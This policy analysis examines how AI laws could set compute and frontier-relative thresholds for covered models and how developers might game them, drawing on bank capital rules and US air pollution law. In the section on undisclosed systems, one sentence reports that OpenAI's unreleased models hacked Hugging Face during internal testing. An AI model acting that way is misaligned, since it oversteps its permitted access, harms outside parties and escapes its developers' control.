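The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applied stricter rules to bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets, and Congress did not index that threshold. Bankers and many legislators came to think it was too low, and in 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion, while allowing the Federal Reserve to keep stricter rules for banks above $100 billion. If the original threshold had grown with national output, it would have reached only about $69 billion by then. Most of the fivefold increase therefore reflected a different view of which banks needed strict rules, and indexing would not have settled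 that disagreement.

Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, asked the Senate in 2015 to raise the threshold, which the bank was then approaching. The bank failed in March 2023, a few months after reporting about $209 billion in assets. In its review, the Federal Reserve found that the lighter standards it adopted after the 2018 law had impeded effective supervision. Poor management and slow supervisors also contributed. Still, the case shows that if a number stays fixed until pressure builds, legislators may use the complaint that it is out of date to make a much larger change than its age would justify.

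### Choosing a scheme

| Scheme | Predictability for developers | Speed | Exposure to lobbying | Fit to leading systems | Fit to a level of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | Low, unless reviews have set dates | Months, once officials decide to act | High at each decision | Good if revisions are frequent | Good if officials test models |
| New statute | High until the law changes | A year or more | High, and changes may be large | Poor | Poor |
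| Yearly growth factor | Very high | Automatic | Low after the law passes | Good while the growth estimate holds | Poor, because efficiency gains are uncertain |
| Limit in money | Moderate, because prices vary | Automatic | Low, though developers estimate the cost | Partial, because the leaders' budgets grow faster | Poor |
| Hardware price index | High within each year | Yearly | Moderate, over what to include | Partial, for the same reason | Poor |
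| Efficiency index | Low | Depends on new tests | High, over the choice of tests | Poor | Good if the tests are sound |

A growth factor is the most attractive formula for leading systems because anyone can calculate next year's limit today. But it can't be adjusted for new information, and the record since 2023 shows how quickly a respected growth estimate can become wrong. Heim and Koessler would let regulators override even an automatic limit. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to provide for replacing the metric itself, which no index can do. Adjusted peak performance, for example, would have ranked AI chips in the wrong order even if its limit had been indexed perfectly.

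Once regulators can override a formula, the formula mainly determines what happens when they do nothing, which the European experience suggests will be often. Without intervention, a fixed limit covers more models each year, which takes up developers' and officials' time, while a limit that rises too fast releases models from the law without anyone having examined them. A lawmaker who considers the second error worse could make the limit rise more slowly than the best estimate of growth, such as twofold a year when researchers report fourfold, and rely on reviews to raise it further. A limit that started at 10^26 in 2023 and doubled every year would have reached 8 × 10^26 in 2026, close to outside estimates of the leading runs.

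For a limit tied to danger, the cautious default is the opposite one, in which the limit falls unless officials find evidence against lowering it. Efficiency gains make a fixed limit too high, so leaving it unchanged lets dangerous models escape regulation. But a falling limit would soon bring universities and small companies under the law, along with old models that nobody worries about. Legislators would probably find this harder to defend than a rising limit, even if the evidence for it were equally good.

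## How do frontier-relative definitions work, and whom do they cover?

An indexed limit goes wrong when legislators misjudge how fast the leading systems will grow. Frontier-relative definitions need no such forecast, because officials compare models with the leading systems. Kumar and Manning estimate that about 15 new models a year will be trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, and that this number will hardly change before 2029. A law that covered only those models would give regulators a steady workload, unlike Europe's fixed limit. But the estimate depends on how developers divide compute between large and small runs. Such a law would also stop covering a dangerous model once the leading systems had moved far enough ahead of it.

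### Choosing a reference point

Kumar and Manning's "frontier-connected thresholds" are set relative to the largest training run at any given time. If the largest run so far used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates, a limit at a tenth of that would now be 5 × 10^25. If it used 10^27, as David Sacks estimates, the limit would be 10^26. In October, according to 24/7 Wall St., Sacks asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. It would not count as frontier under this definition, because it is below the limit on either estimate.

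Other definitions compare models' capabilities. In 2023, the British government defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several competing definitions. It also quotes an almost identical definition, without the word "today's", from the safety commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

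The word "today" in the British definition can be read in two ways. If it means the day the government published the definition, the standard is fixed, and every model as good as the best of 2023 will always meet it. If it means the day someone applies the definition, the standard rises with each better model. A strict reader would then include only models that equal the best, while a generous one might include the top twenty, since the definition gives no number. The wording is good enough for a statement of intent, but a developer could not tell from it whether a law applied.

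The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body funded by its member companies, uses a more exact definition to decide which companies can join. *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". Developers can show this with ordinary benchmarks or with tests for high-risk capabilities. A model therefore keeps its status until an equal or better one has been in wide use for a year. If a company releases the best model in January and a rival releases a better one in April, the first model qualifies until the following April.

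The forum made its definition broader than the current state of the art so that more companies could contribute to its work. That is a sensible aim for a membership rule, but a regulator with few staff might want a narrower definition.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose independent audits for developers of frontier AI, defined as general-purpose systems "no more than a year behind" the best. This is close to the forum's definition, except that a model would qualify by merely equaling last year's best. The state of the art could also include unreleased models, which would raise the standard. Suppose a company finishes the world's best model in January and releases it in June. If unreleased models count, a rival the next February would have to match that model to be within a year of the state of the art. Under the forum's definition, the rival would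 only have to beat models that had been in wide use since the previous February.

The table applies these definitions to five invented models, with scores from a general test of capability. Last year's leader has been on the market for 13 months, and the first model to beat it has been on the market for six months.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | At least a tenth of the largest run | Equal to the best model | Within a year of the best (Frontier Model Forum; Brundage and colleagues) |
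|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current leader | 10^27 | 160 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Efficient rival | 6 × 10^25 | 155 | No | No | Yes |
| Last year's leader | 2.2 × 10^26 | 140 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wasteful newcomer | 3 × 10^26 | 130 | Yes | No | No |
| Cheap newcomer | 3 × 10^25 | 138 | No | No | No |

The compute definition covers the worst of the five models but not the second-best in the world. Anthropic has disclosed that it advanced the frontier with models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that the efficient rival is realistic. None of the definitions covers the cheap newcomer, although it is almost as capable as last year's leader.

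Export officials have a reason to use a different reference point, the best open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Withholding a closed model achieves little if the buyer can download an equally capable one. A limit set at that level would rise only when someone published a better open model, regardless of how capable the leading companies' closed models became. Representative Moolenaar similarly wanted to set chip limits relative to what China could already make.

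### Measuring from a developer's own models

A developer can also use its own earlier models as the baseline. Anthropic used to run its full set of safety tests when a model reached four times the "effective compute" of one it had already tested. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so a model trained with twice the compute and methods twice as efficient would reach the trigger.

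Anthropic said in 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached the trigger for full tests. But the model solved 64 per cent of the problems in an internal programming test, compared with 38 per cent for Claude 3 Opus. Critics thought a jump of that size should have required the full tests. One suggestion was to predict each model's scores in advance and reconsider the trigger if a model did much better than expected.

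Without the adjustment for methods, a trigger of this kind can mislead even more. Suppose a developer replaces a model with one that has a third as many parameters and trains it on nine times as much data. The new model takes three times the compute and performs about as well. The developer then trains a third model, with three times the parameters of the first and three times its data. All the improvement comes in this step, but the third model takes only three times the compute of the second, so it doesn't reach a fourfold trigger measured from the last model trained. It would reach the trigger if compute were measured from the last model that went through the full tests. Here that is the first model, and the third takes nine times its compute.

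The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how its members handle such comparisons. Many set an increase in performance, or a period of time, after which they will test a model more thoroughly, even if it seems far from dangerous. The time condition is useful because small improvements can add up even if none is large enough to trigger testing on its own.

Anthropic now uses both fixed and relative definitions. Its June 2026 proposal for mandatory independent testing combines a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP with financial conditions (Quartz, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced a voluntary pledge with a relative trigger. For 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies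 how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticises the wait as far too short.

How often the wait applies depends on whose frontier Anthropic means. If it means the best model from any company, Anthropic could train a model much stronger than its last one without having to wait, as long as a competitor's model was stronger still. If it means Anthropic's own best model, the wait would apply to every major release. The company's own best model seems the better reference point for a wait meant to stop a company from speeding up its own research.

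### How many models would a law cover?

Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year within one order of magnitude of the largest training run, with a 90 per cent interval of 6 to 35. The actual numbers were 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. The forecast is close to the average of about 13 for those years, but the annual number varied almost threefold.

Ravindran and colleagues also say that tying a limit to the largest runs may keep the number of regulated models manageable. With 15 new models a year, the European AI Office could assign two of its 36 enforcement staff to each. Under the fixed European limit, by contrast, the number of new models rises every year.

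The calculation below, which is not from their paper, explains why the number should stay level while total compute grows about fourfold a year. It uses two parts of their forecasting method: the largest run's share of each year's training compute, and the tenfold rise in compute from one band of model sizes to the next.

1. Let *M* be the compute of the largest run and *s* its share of all training compute that year. The total is then *M*/*s*.
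2. If each band uses ten times as much as the one below, all models up to any size *x* together use *x*/*s*. At *x* = *M*, this gives the whole total.
3. Models between *x* and a slightly larger size, *x* + *dx*, therefore use *dx*/*s* between them. Each one takes *x*, so there are *dx*/(*s* × *x*) of them.
4. Adding these up from *M*/10^*d* to *M* gives the number of models within *d* orders of magnitude of the leader:

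N = ln(10^d) ÷ s

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula does not depend on *M*, the size of the largest run. If every developer trains with four times as much compute next year, the number of models within a factor of ten of the leader stays the same.

Kumar and Manning let the share *s* vary between 5 and 50 per cent. The geometric mean of that range is 15.8 per cent.

| Distance from the largest run | *s* = 5% | *s* = 15.8% | *s* = 50% |
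|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 orders of magnitude (about a third of its compute) | 23 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 order of magnitude (a tenth) | 46 | 15 | 5 |
| 1.5 orders of magnitude (about a thirtieth) | 69 | 22 | 7 |

The middle column reproduces their median, and the outer columns bracket their interval of 6 to 35. The formula explains why the forecast is level, but it predicts the number for a particular year poorly. In 2023, Gemini Ultra accounted for about 37 per cent of the training compute in their data, which implies six models within a factor of ten. There were 11, because the others were mostly much smaller than Gemini Ultra.

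The formula also roughly converts between distance in compute and in time. If each year the leaders' compute grows 4.5-fold and methods become three times as efficient, a developer using current methods can match last year's best model with about a thirteenth of the current leader's compute. At a share of 15.8 per cent, about 16 models a year would be that close, nearly the same number as for a limit at a tenth of the leader's compute. If compute only doubled each year and efficiency improved 1.5-fold, matching last year's best would take a third of the leader's compute, and only about seven models would qualify. A limit set in months therefore narrows when progress slows, while one set at a tenth of the leader's compute does not.

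### What could change the number

The forecast is flat because Kumar and Manning assume that the largest run's share of training compute stays in the same range. If that share halves, the number of models near the frontier doubles. Epoch AI accounts for this uncertainty in its own projections by varying the number of models near the largest run, one of three inputs it changes between scenarios.

The share may well change. Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI at present, but that the top companies may take a much larger part of the world's total within a few years. This could move the number of covered models in either direction, because what matters is the size of the largest single run:

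- If one company had half of all training compute and put half of its own into one run, the share would be 25 per cent and about nine models a year would be within a factor of ten.
- If five companies had equal amounts and each put a third of its own into its largest run, the share would be about 7 per cent and the number about 35.

So a market with a few equal leaders that each train several large models could produce more covered models than a market with one dominant company.

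The number of models covered at any one time also depends on how long each model stays covered. If the leaders' compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a new leader falls to a tenth of the largest run's compute after 18 months and is no longer covered. Models that start further behind leave sooner, and the average stay is about nine months. With 15 new models a year, the law would cover about 11 at once. If growth slowed to twofold a year, the average stay would be about 20 months and the law would cover about 25 models at once, more than twice as many.

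An error in measuring the largest training run shifts the limit for every other developer. The two estimates of today's largest run put the limit at either 5 × 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. By the formula, about four new models a year would fall between them, and their developers could not know whether the law applied to them until someone settled how much compute a competitor had used. Under a fixed limit, a developer needs to know only its own total. Companies might also make this worse by deliberately influencing the reference point.

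### When the leaders move on

The main objection to relative definitions is that a model that can help someone make a weapon does not become safer when a competitor releases a better one. This objection is strong if a law is meant to address danger. If the limit were a tenth of the largest training run, the law would allow the developer of such a model to drop its safeguards 18 months after leading the field.

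Developers face a similar problem when they assess risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) compares static baselines with dynamic ones, which account for changes in existing risks. Dynamic baselines let companies respond to those changes, but they may also lead to "risk creep". If each new model adds 5 per cent to the risk from the models before it, each increase looks small, but the risk doubles after about 14 releases. The forum also says static baselines could hold back a careful company while less careful ones carry on, and it regards the choice between the two as an open question.

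Lawmakers can partly answer the objection by fixing a model's status when its developer releases it. A model that was at the frontier on release would then stay covered for as long as anyone offered it. But other developers could later train models with the same abilities that might never be near the frontier. Audits of whole companies have the same gap. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a developer's security, internal use of AI and decision-making as well as its individual models. Auditors could then examine an older model from a leading company, but not an equally capable one from a company two years behind.

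New copies become exempt sooner than the original does. Suppose the leading model needs *C* operations and turns out to be dangerous. If the leaders' compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the limit after *t* years is *C* × g^t ÷ 10. If efficiency improves by a factor of *e* each year, a new model with the same capability needs only *C* ÷ e^t. It falls below the limit when:

(g × e)^t = 10

| Yearly growth in the leaders' compute | Yearly efficiency gain | Original model falls below the limit | New model of equal capability falls below the limit |
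|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 3-fold | After 18 months | After 11 months |
| 4.5-fold | 1.5-fold | After 18 months | After 14 months |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | After 40 months | After 15 months |
| 2-fold | 1.5-fold | After 40 months | After 25 months |

At the faster rates, less than a year after the dangerous capability first appeared, a company could reproduce it without being covered by the law. Under the Frontier Model Forum's definition and that of Brundage and colleagues, this would take roughly a year whatever the trends, because both are based on capability and a period set in months. The forum's period starts only when a better model comes into wide use, so the wait can be longer.

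### Could defences improve first?

Defenders of relative limits can reply that the interval is useful. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that a capability reaches smaller developers only after the leaders have had it, so the leaders' models give early warning. If the leading companies test for dangers and share what they find, governments can prepare defences before the capability spreads. By the time a model leaves the law's scope, the harm it could do may be much harder to carry out.

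The history of AI research gives this some support. Epoch AI points out that scaling laws, reasoning models and language models based on the transformer all came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute. Companies with less compute may benefit later as the knowledge spreads. But that evidence concerns methods, and a smaller company can sometimes combine known methods better than the company that invented them. A regulator that picked its early-warning models by compute alone could also watch the wrong company, as Anthropic's low training totals suggest.

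Whether a year is enough depends on the danger. Software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks of learning about it, although many users take far longer to install the fix. Building vaccine factories and stockpiling protective equipment takes years. A relative limit might therefore allow enough time for some cyber risks but far too little for biological ones. In both cases, the reply holds only if someone builds the defences, and a law that only selects models for testing doesn't ensure that.

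The Frontier Model Forum recommends a comparison to developers that suggests a better reason for releasing a model. A developer can treat a new model as acceptable if it is less capable than a model already judged safe without safeguards, or if it resembles a model that safeguards made safe and has similar safeguards itself. Both comparisons use a model whose risk someone has assessed. Being weaker than the current leader is not evidence of safety, since the leader may be extremely dangerous.

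A regulator could combine frontier-relative and fixed limits. It could examine each leading model when it appears and exempt others with the same abilities if the model proved harmless. If the model proved dangerous, the regulator could make it a permanent reference point and require safeguards for any later model that matched it in the relevant tests, even one far behind the leaders. This safeguard requirement is a fixed limit on capability, so it would depend on good tests.

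### Adding a fixed floor

A lawmaker might prefer to combine the two limits in advance. The Frontier Model Forum describes a simple version that some developers use internally. Models below a basic FLOP threshold can skip detailed tests for dangerous capabilities, unless they have specialised abilities, as a model trained mainly on biological sequences might. For models above the threshold, expected performance relative to the frontier helps determine which tests they need.

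The effect of adding a fixed limit to a law that has a relative one depends on whether a model must exceed both limits or just one. In this table, the largest training run starts at 10^26 FLOP and grows 4.5-fold a year. The relative limit is a tenth of the largest run, and the fixed limit is 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Years later | Relative limit alone (FLOP) | Law covers models above both limits | Law covers models above either limit |
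|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 9.1 × 10^26 | 9.1 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |

If a model must exceed both a fixed threshold and a frontier-relative one, the fixed threshold acts as a floor. It exempts small models at first, but the relative threshold soon rises above it, and then it has no effect. The fixed threshold therefore doesn't extend coverage to dangerous models that the leaders have overtaken.

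If exceeding either limit is enough, those models stay covered. But from the first year on, any model above the relative limit is also above the fixed one, so the law works as an ordinary fixed limit and covers more models every year. Combining the limits this way does not give a lawmaker both a steady count and lasting coverage of dangerous models.

The combination is more useful if each limit triggers different duties. Developers of models near the frontier could have the more demanding duties, such as independent testing before release, while developers of any model above the fixed limit would have lighter ones, such as securing the model against theft and reporting serious incidents. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar tiers within their relative definition. They recommend a basic level of audit, matching the best current practice, for all frontier developers. For the companies closest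 to the state of the art, they want auditors to see more confidential information and rely less on the company's own statements.

Kumar and Manning's median estimates imply that a fixed limit of 10^26 FLOP would place about 81 models under the lighter duties by the end of 2028, while around 15 new models a year would face the full examination. That is a more realistic workload than examining all 81. If the fixed limit was meant to track danger, it would still have to fall as methods improved. Biological models would need a separate rule, since they can be dangerous with far less compute than either limit.

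## How can the reference point be gamed?

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to fall just below an American export limit. A company can do this under any limit, but under a fixed one it affects only whether its own products are covered. A frontier-relative limit also depends on what other companies build and disclose, so a company or government can change which systems a law covers by moving the reference point. Regulators can make this harder by measuring from several systems instead of one, but the limit then responds more slowly to real progress.

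### One exceptional training run

Suppose five developers have completed the largest training runs so far, using 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 × 10^26 FLOP. A law covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run. The threshold is then 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the law covers all five models.

A sixth developer then completes a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP. The limit rises to 2 × 10^26, and the law no longer covers the smallest of the original five models, although that model has not changed. The model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP is exactly at the limit, so a law that applied only to models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute would not cover it either.

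If the limit were a tenth of the third-largest run, it would start at 3 × 10^25. The new run would push the old second-largest run into third place, so the limit would rise only to 4 × 10^25, and the law would cover all six models. The table adds another possible reference point, the average of the five largest runs, and shows what happens if three developers complete runs of 2 × 10^27.

| Reference point (the limit is a tenth of it) | Limit at first (FLOP) | After one exceptional run | After three exceptional runs |
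|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Average of the five largest | 3 × 10^25 | 6.8 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Third-largest run | 3 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |

A limit based on the third-largest training run does not depend on the size of the two largest. But one company could raise the limit by training three very large models itself, so the law should count only the largest run from each developer and its subsidiaries.

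The drawback is that the limit barely moves when one company really pulls far ahead. After the sixth developer's run, the limit of 4 × 10^25 is a fiftieth of the largest run. A law meant for the few leading systems would then cover models much further behind than its drafters intended. The drafters could choose a larger fraction of the third-largest run, but the right fraction depends on the gaps between the leaders.

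Those gaps vary a lot. Kumar and Manning found that the largest run used 78 per cent of the year's recorded training compute in 2018, 46 per cent in 2020 and 15 per cent in 2022. By the formula in the previous section, a 46 per cent share puts about five models within a factor of ten of the leader, and a 15 per cent share puts about 15 there, fairly close to the actual numbers in those years. If a law sets its threshold relative to the largest run alone, one developer's decision about one model can double or halve the regulator's work.

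A developer is unlikely to train a huge model just to move the limit. By the cost estimates given earlier, a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP cost about $740 million in mid-2026. The company that paid for it would still have to comply, while its smaller competitors would not. The company might gain if it also had many smaller models. For example, training one model at 2 × 10^27 FLOP would free its eight models of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP each from the law.

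Exaggerating the size of a training run costs far less than completing a larger one. A developer that wants to impress investors may announce a larger run than it completed, and the limit would rise for everyone if regulators believed it. Regulators should therefore use a run as the reference only after they have seen records of the chips and time it took. Checking would delay some justified increases in the limit by a few months.

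### Averages over time and limits that never fall

A regulator can also reduce the effect of a single run by averaging over several years. Suppose the largest runs of the two previous years used 1 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and this year's used 5 × 10^26. The three-year average is 3 × 10^26, so a limit set at a tenth of it is 3 × 10^25. If someone completes a run of 2 × 10^27 this year, the limit rises to 8 × 10^25, which still covers the smallest of the five original models.

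An exceptional run stays in the average for three years. The average also lags behind the leaders, and the gap depends on how fast they are growing. The three-year average is 42 per cent of the latest figure if the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year, and 58 per cent if it doubles each year. If a lawmaker chose a fraction of the average to suit fast growth, the limit would be too high relative to the leaders when growth slowed.

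If a law compares models with the best one on sale, the company that sells that model can lower the limit by withdrawing it. Smaller developers may then have duties they had not planned for. Lawmakers can prevent this by stating that the limit never falls.

Such a rule also preserves mistakes. Suppose the largest genuine run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a regulator accepts a false report of 2 × 10^27. If genuine runs grow 2.5-fold a year, they will take about 18 months to reach the false figure, and until then the limit will be too high. The law should let the regulator reverse an increase that was based on a false report, even though some developers will have relied on the higher limit.

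### Banks at the end of the year

Banking supervisors have used a moving reference for more than a decade. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, scores around 80 large banks on how much their failure could harm the financial system. It divides each bank's figure for an activity, such as cross-border lending, by the total for all banks in the sample. *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* (Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, 2021) compares the result to a global market share.

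A bank's score is the weighted average of its shares across 12 such indicators (the committee has since added a thirteenth), in hundredths of a percentage point. A bank that scores 130 or more counts as globally systemically important and must hold extra capital equal to at least 1 per cent of its assets, weighted by risk. The extra requirement rises by at least half a percentage point for every further 100 points.

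A bank can lower its score by shrinking its business just before the reporting date, which supervisors call window dressing. Suppose two banks each hold 5 of the 100 units of some activity in the sample, so each scores 500 on that indicator. One cuts its holding to 4.5 on the reporting date. The total falls to 99.5, that bank's score falls to 452, and the other's rises to 503. The scores of the remaining banks in the sample also rise slightly. Garcia and colleagues point out that this gives the other banks a further reason to shrink too.

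Ten of the 12 indicators, carrying 87 per cent of the weight, used figures from the last day of the bank's financial year. Garcia and colleagues used quarterly data on 166 EU banks from 2014 to 2020 to estimate what the scores would have been at other times. The scores of the systemically important banks fell by almost 20 points on average at year-end, and by more than 70 for some. Without the fall, up to 13 banks would have faced tougher treatment in at least one year. Three would have joined the list, and ten would have moved into a higher capital band. Together the 13 saved about €31 billion a year in required capital.

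Banks may shrink in December for other reasons, such as taxes or their customers' own accounts. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, separated the effect of the scores from these other causes. They followed 70 of the world's largest banks from 2010 to 2022 and compared those close to a capital threshold, which had most to gain from a lower score, with the rest. The two groups behaved similarly before the capital requirements took effect in 2016. Afterwards, banks near a threshold cut their derivatives contracts significantly more at year-end.

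Naylor and colleagues attribute about half of the year-end fall in these contracts to the scoring system. That half has a notional value (the sum used to calculate the contracts' payments) of €30 trillion, about 5 per cent of the world total. Derivatives make up less than 7 per cent of a bank's score, but banks can adjust them quickly.

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (March 2024) called window dressing "unacceptable" and proposed replacing year-end figures with averages over the year. GFMA, IIF and ISDA, three financial trade associations, replied that the proposal lacked robust evidence of such behaviour. The evidence on derivatives is stronger than they suggest, although Naylor and colleagues were less sure about repos, a form of short-term secured lending. The Basel Committee still used year-end figures for its 2025 assessment.

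Averaging has reduced this kind of gaming in bank regulation. Garcia and colleagues cite research on American banks in the 1970s and 1980s, which found that much of the window dressing of capital ratios disappeared when regulators made more use of quarterly averages. Naylor and colleagues cite a comparison of banks under different versions of another rule, the leverage ratio. It found that EU banks, which could report their quarter-end positions, withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks that had to average their daily positions.

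Averaging over the year would help less with AI than with banks, because a developer can't undo a training run the way a bank can shrink its balance sheet for a day and rebuild it in January. But a developer can choose when to finish or announce a run. If a regulator set the limit every January from the runs announced by then, a company could wait until February. Dating each run by the end of training instead would remove the benefit of a late announcement, provided that the regulator eventually learned the date. A single AI developer may also set the whole reference point, whereas one bank among 80 can hardly move the total.

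### A second score that doesn't move

The United States gives its systemically important banks a second score, and each bank must meet the higher of the two resulting capital requirements. For most of this score, officials multiply a bank's figures by fixed coefficients derived from the global totals at the end of 2012 and 2013. According to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), the coefficients were fixed to make the score predictable. Other banks' behaviour can't change a bank's second score, so the bank knows what it must do to reduce it.

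But the fixed score goes out of date as the economy grows. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the fixed scores of the eight American banks rose by 18 per cent in total, while their relative scores fell by 3 per cent. In March 2026, the Federal Reserve proposed dividing the main coefficients by 1.2 to remove this difference, and then adjusting them each year for growth in national output.

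The adjustment would use average growth over three years and would stop whenever that average was negative, so that a recession didn't increase the banks' capital requirements. Later growth would have to make up for the fall before the adjustment resumed. The limit would therefore never tighten on its own, and officials can accept this because national output rarely shrinks for long.

Once the coefficients no longer depended on other banks, the dispute shifted to the base year. The Financial Services Forum's *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, from a trade group for the largest American banks, asks officials to adjust for all growth since the end of 2012, which it puts at 91 per cent. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, opposes any one-time reduction. A bank that now scores 500 points would score 417 under the Federal Reserve's proposal and 262 under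 the trade group's. The Federal Reserve expected to complete the rule shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, published on 1 December 2026.

The proposal also addresses window dressing, with requirements based on the cost of better data for each indicator. Banks would average daily figures for derivatives and securities that they can trade quickly, which they mostly track daily already. They would average monthly figures for items that are hard to value or that staff have to classify by hand, such as some claims on foreign borrowers. An AI regulator could similarly focus mainly on the figures that a developer can most easily change.

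Officials wanted a bank's reliance on short-term funding from financial markets to make up 20 per cent of the second score, but from the start it has made up about 30 per cent. This is partly because officials had little good data when they set the multiplier, as banks were still working out how to measure this funding. Developers' first reports of training compute may be just as uneven, so a reference point based on them should be designed to be easy to correct.

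### Undisclosed systems

A regulator can't base a limit on a system it doesn't know about. If the developer of the 2 × 10^27 FLOP model in the earlier example kept it secret, officials would leave the limit at 5 × 10^25 instead of raising it to 2 × 10^26. Smaller developers would keep duties that were no longer intended for them, while the most capable system escaped examination. The company might want secrecy for commercial reasons alone, but it would also benefit from the extra burden on its competitors. Secrecy would distort a limit based on the third-largest training run less, leaving it at 3 × 10^25 instead of 4 × 10^25.

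Lawmakers can avoid relying on secret information by measuring only from models in wide use, as the Frontier Model Forum does for its membership rule. But such a limit can be far behind the real frontier. Unreleased models can also do harm, as OpenAI's did when they hacked Hugging Face during internal testing.

The alternative is for developers to report every large run to the regulator confidentially, including runs for unreleased models, and for the regulator to publish only the limit. But if the limit is a tenth of the largest run's compute, any competitor can multiply it by ten to learn how much compute the leader used. Basing the limit on an average of several runs hides more. The regulator could also round the limit to 1, 2 or 5 times a power of ten, which would make it somewhat less accurate.

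Confidentiality also prevents developers from checking the number that decides whether a law applies to them. Bank supervisors are more open. Every year, the Basel Committee publishes the sample totals, the individual bank figures behind them, and the cut-off scores, so a bank can recalculate its own result and see which banks moved the total. AI developers guard their compute figures much more closely than banks guard these. An independent auditor with access to the reports could check the calculation for developers, but they would have to trust the auditor.

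Developers may file false reports. Ansari considers cloud companies' billing records the most readily available check. But if a developer divides a training run among several providers, each sees only its own part, and no provider sees what happens in a developer's own data centre. Software can recognise AI training from patterns of power and network use with 95 per cent accuracy when customers cooperate, but researchers have not systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work. Counters built into chips could eventually measure compute directly. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough chips have them. Until then, regulators would depend mainly on inspections and on penalties for false reports.

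### What counts, and who

Honest companies can also report different totals for the same work. Suppose the leading developer used 3 × 10^26 FLOP for its main training run and another 2 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning and generating training data. If the reference includes only the main run, the limit is 3 × 10^25 FLOP and covers a competitor's model trained with 4 × 10^25. If it includes everything, the limit is 5 × 10^25 and the competitor's model is exempt.

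The remedy is to apply one published counting rule to every developer, with separate figures for each stage of training so that officials can recalculate when the rule changes. It will have to change as training methods do, and each revision will move the limit. Measuring capability instead would not avoid such disputes, since researchers also disagree about how to compare models' pretraining loss.

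The Federal Reserve's second score shows how a badly chosen formula can reward the wrong behaviour. A bank's score for short-term funding is currently 350 times its weighted short-term funding divided by its risk-weighted assets. A bank with $300 billion of this funding and $1,500 billion of risk-weighted assets scores 70. If it takes on more risk and those assets rise to $1,750 billion, its score falls to 60, although it still depends on the same amount of unstable funding. The Federal Reserve has proposed using the amount of funding alone.

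American air pollution law shows how much can depend on who belongs to the reference group. In 1970, Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to base limits for hazardous pollutants on the danger to health. *United States Sugar Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2016), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounts what followed. Over the next twenty years, the agency listed only eight pollutants and set standards for seven, because the science was uncertain and the deadlines unrealistic. In 1990, Congress listed almost 200 pollutants itself and told the agency to base the limits on what the cleanest plants achieve.

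The limit for existing plants that emit large amounts must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 per cent of plants in the same category. If the category has fewer than 30 plants, the agency uses the best five. A new plant has to match the best similar plant. The agency can't use cost as a reason to relax these minimum standards, but it must consider cost before setting stricter ones.

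Congress gave up a limit based on danger partly because officials couldn't set one quickly enough. This is also a practical argument for relative limits on AI, although a plant that matches its cleanest competitors may still be dangerous.

The relative standard also led to legal disputes. In *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. Envtl. Protection Agency* (2001), the D.C. Circuit sent back standards for kilns and incinerators that burn hazardous waste because the standards did not reflect what the best performers had achieved. A 2016 case involved about thirty challenges to three rules, roughly half from industry and half from environmental groups.

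In 2010, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits for cement kilns while rewriting the definition of a waste incinerator. Kilns that burned waste would move into the incinerator category, which has separate limits. The proposed definition would have moved nearly a third of all kilns, and the final one moved about 16 per cent by the agency's estimate. The manufacturers argued that some of the cleanest kilns, which had helped to determine the cement limits, would leave the category. In *Portland Cement Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2011), the D.C. Circuit found it arbitrary to calculate limits from plants that the agency was about to remove from the category.

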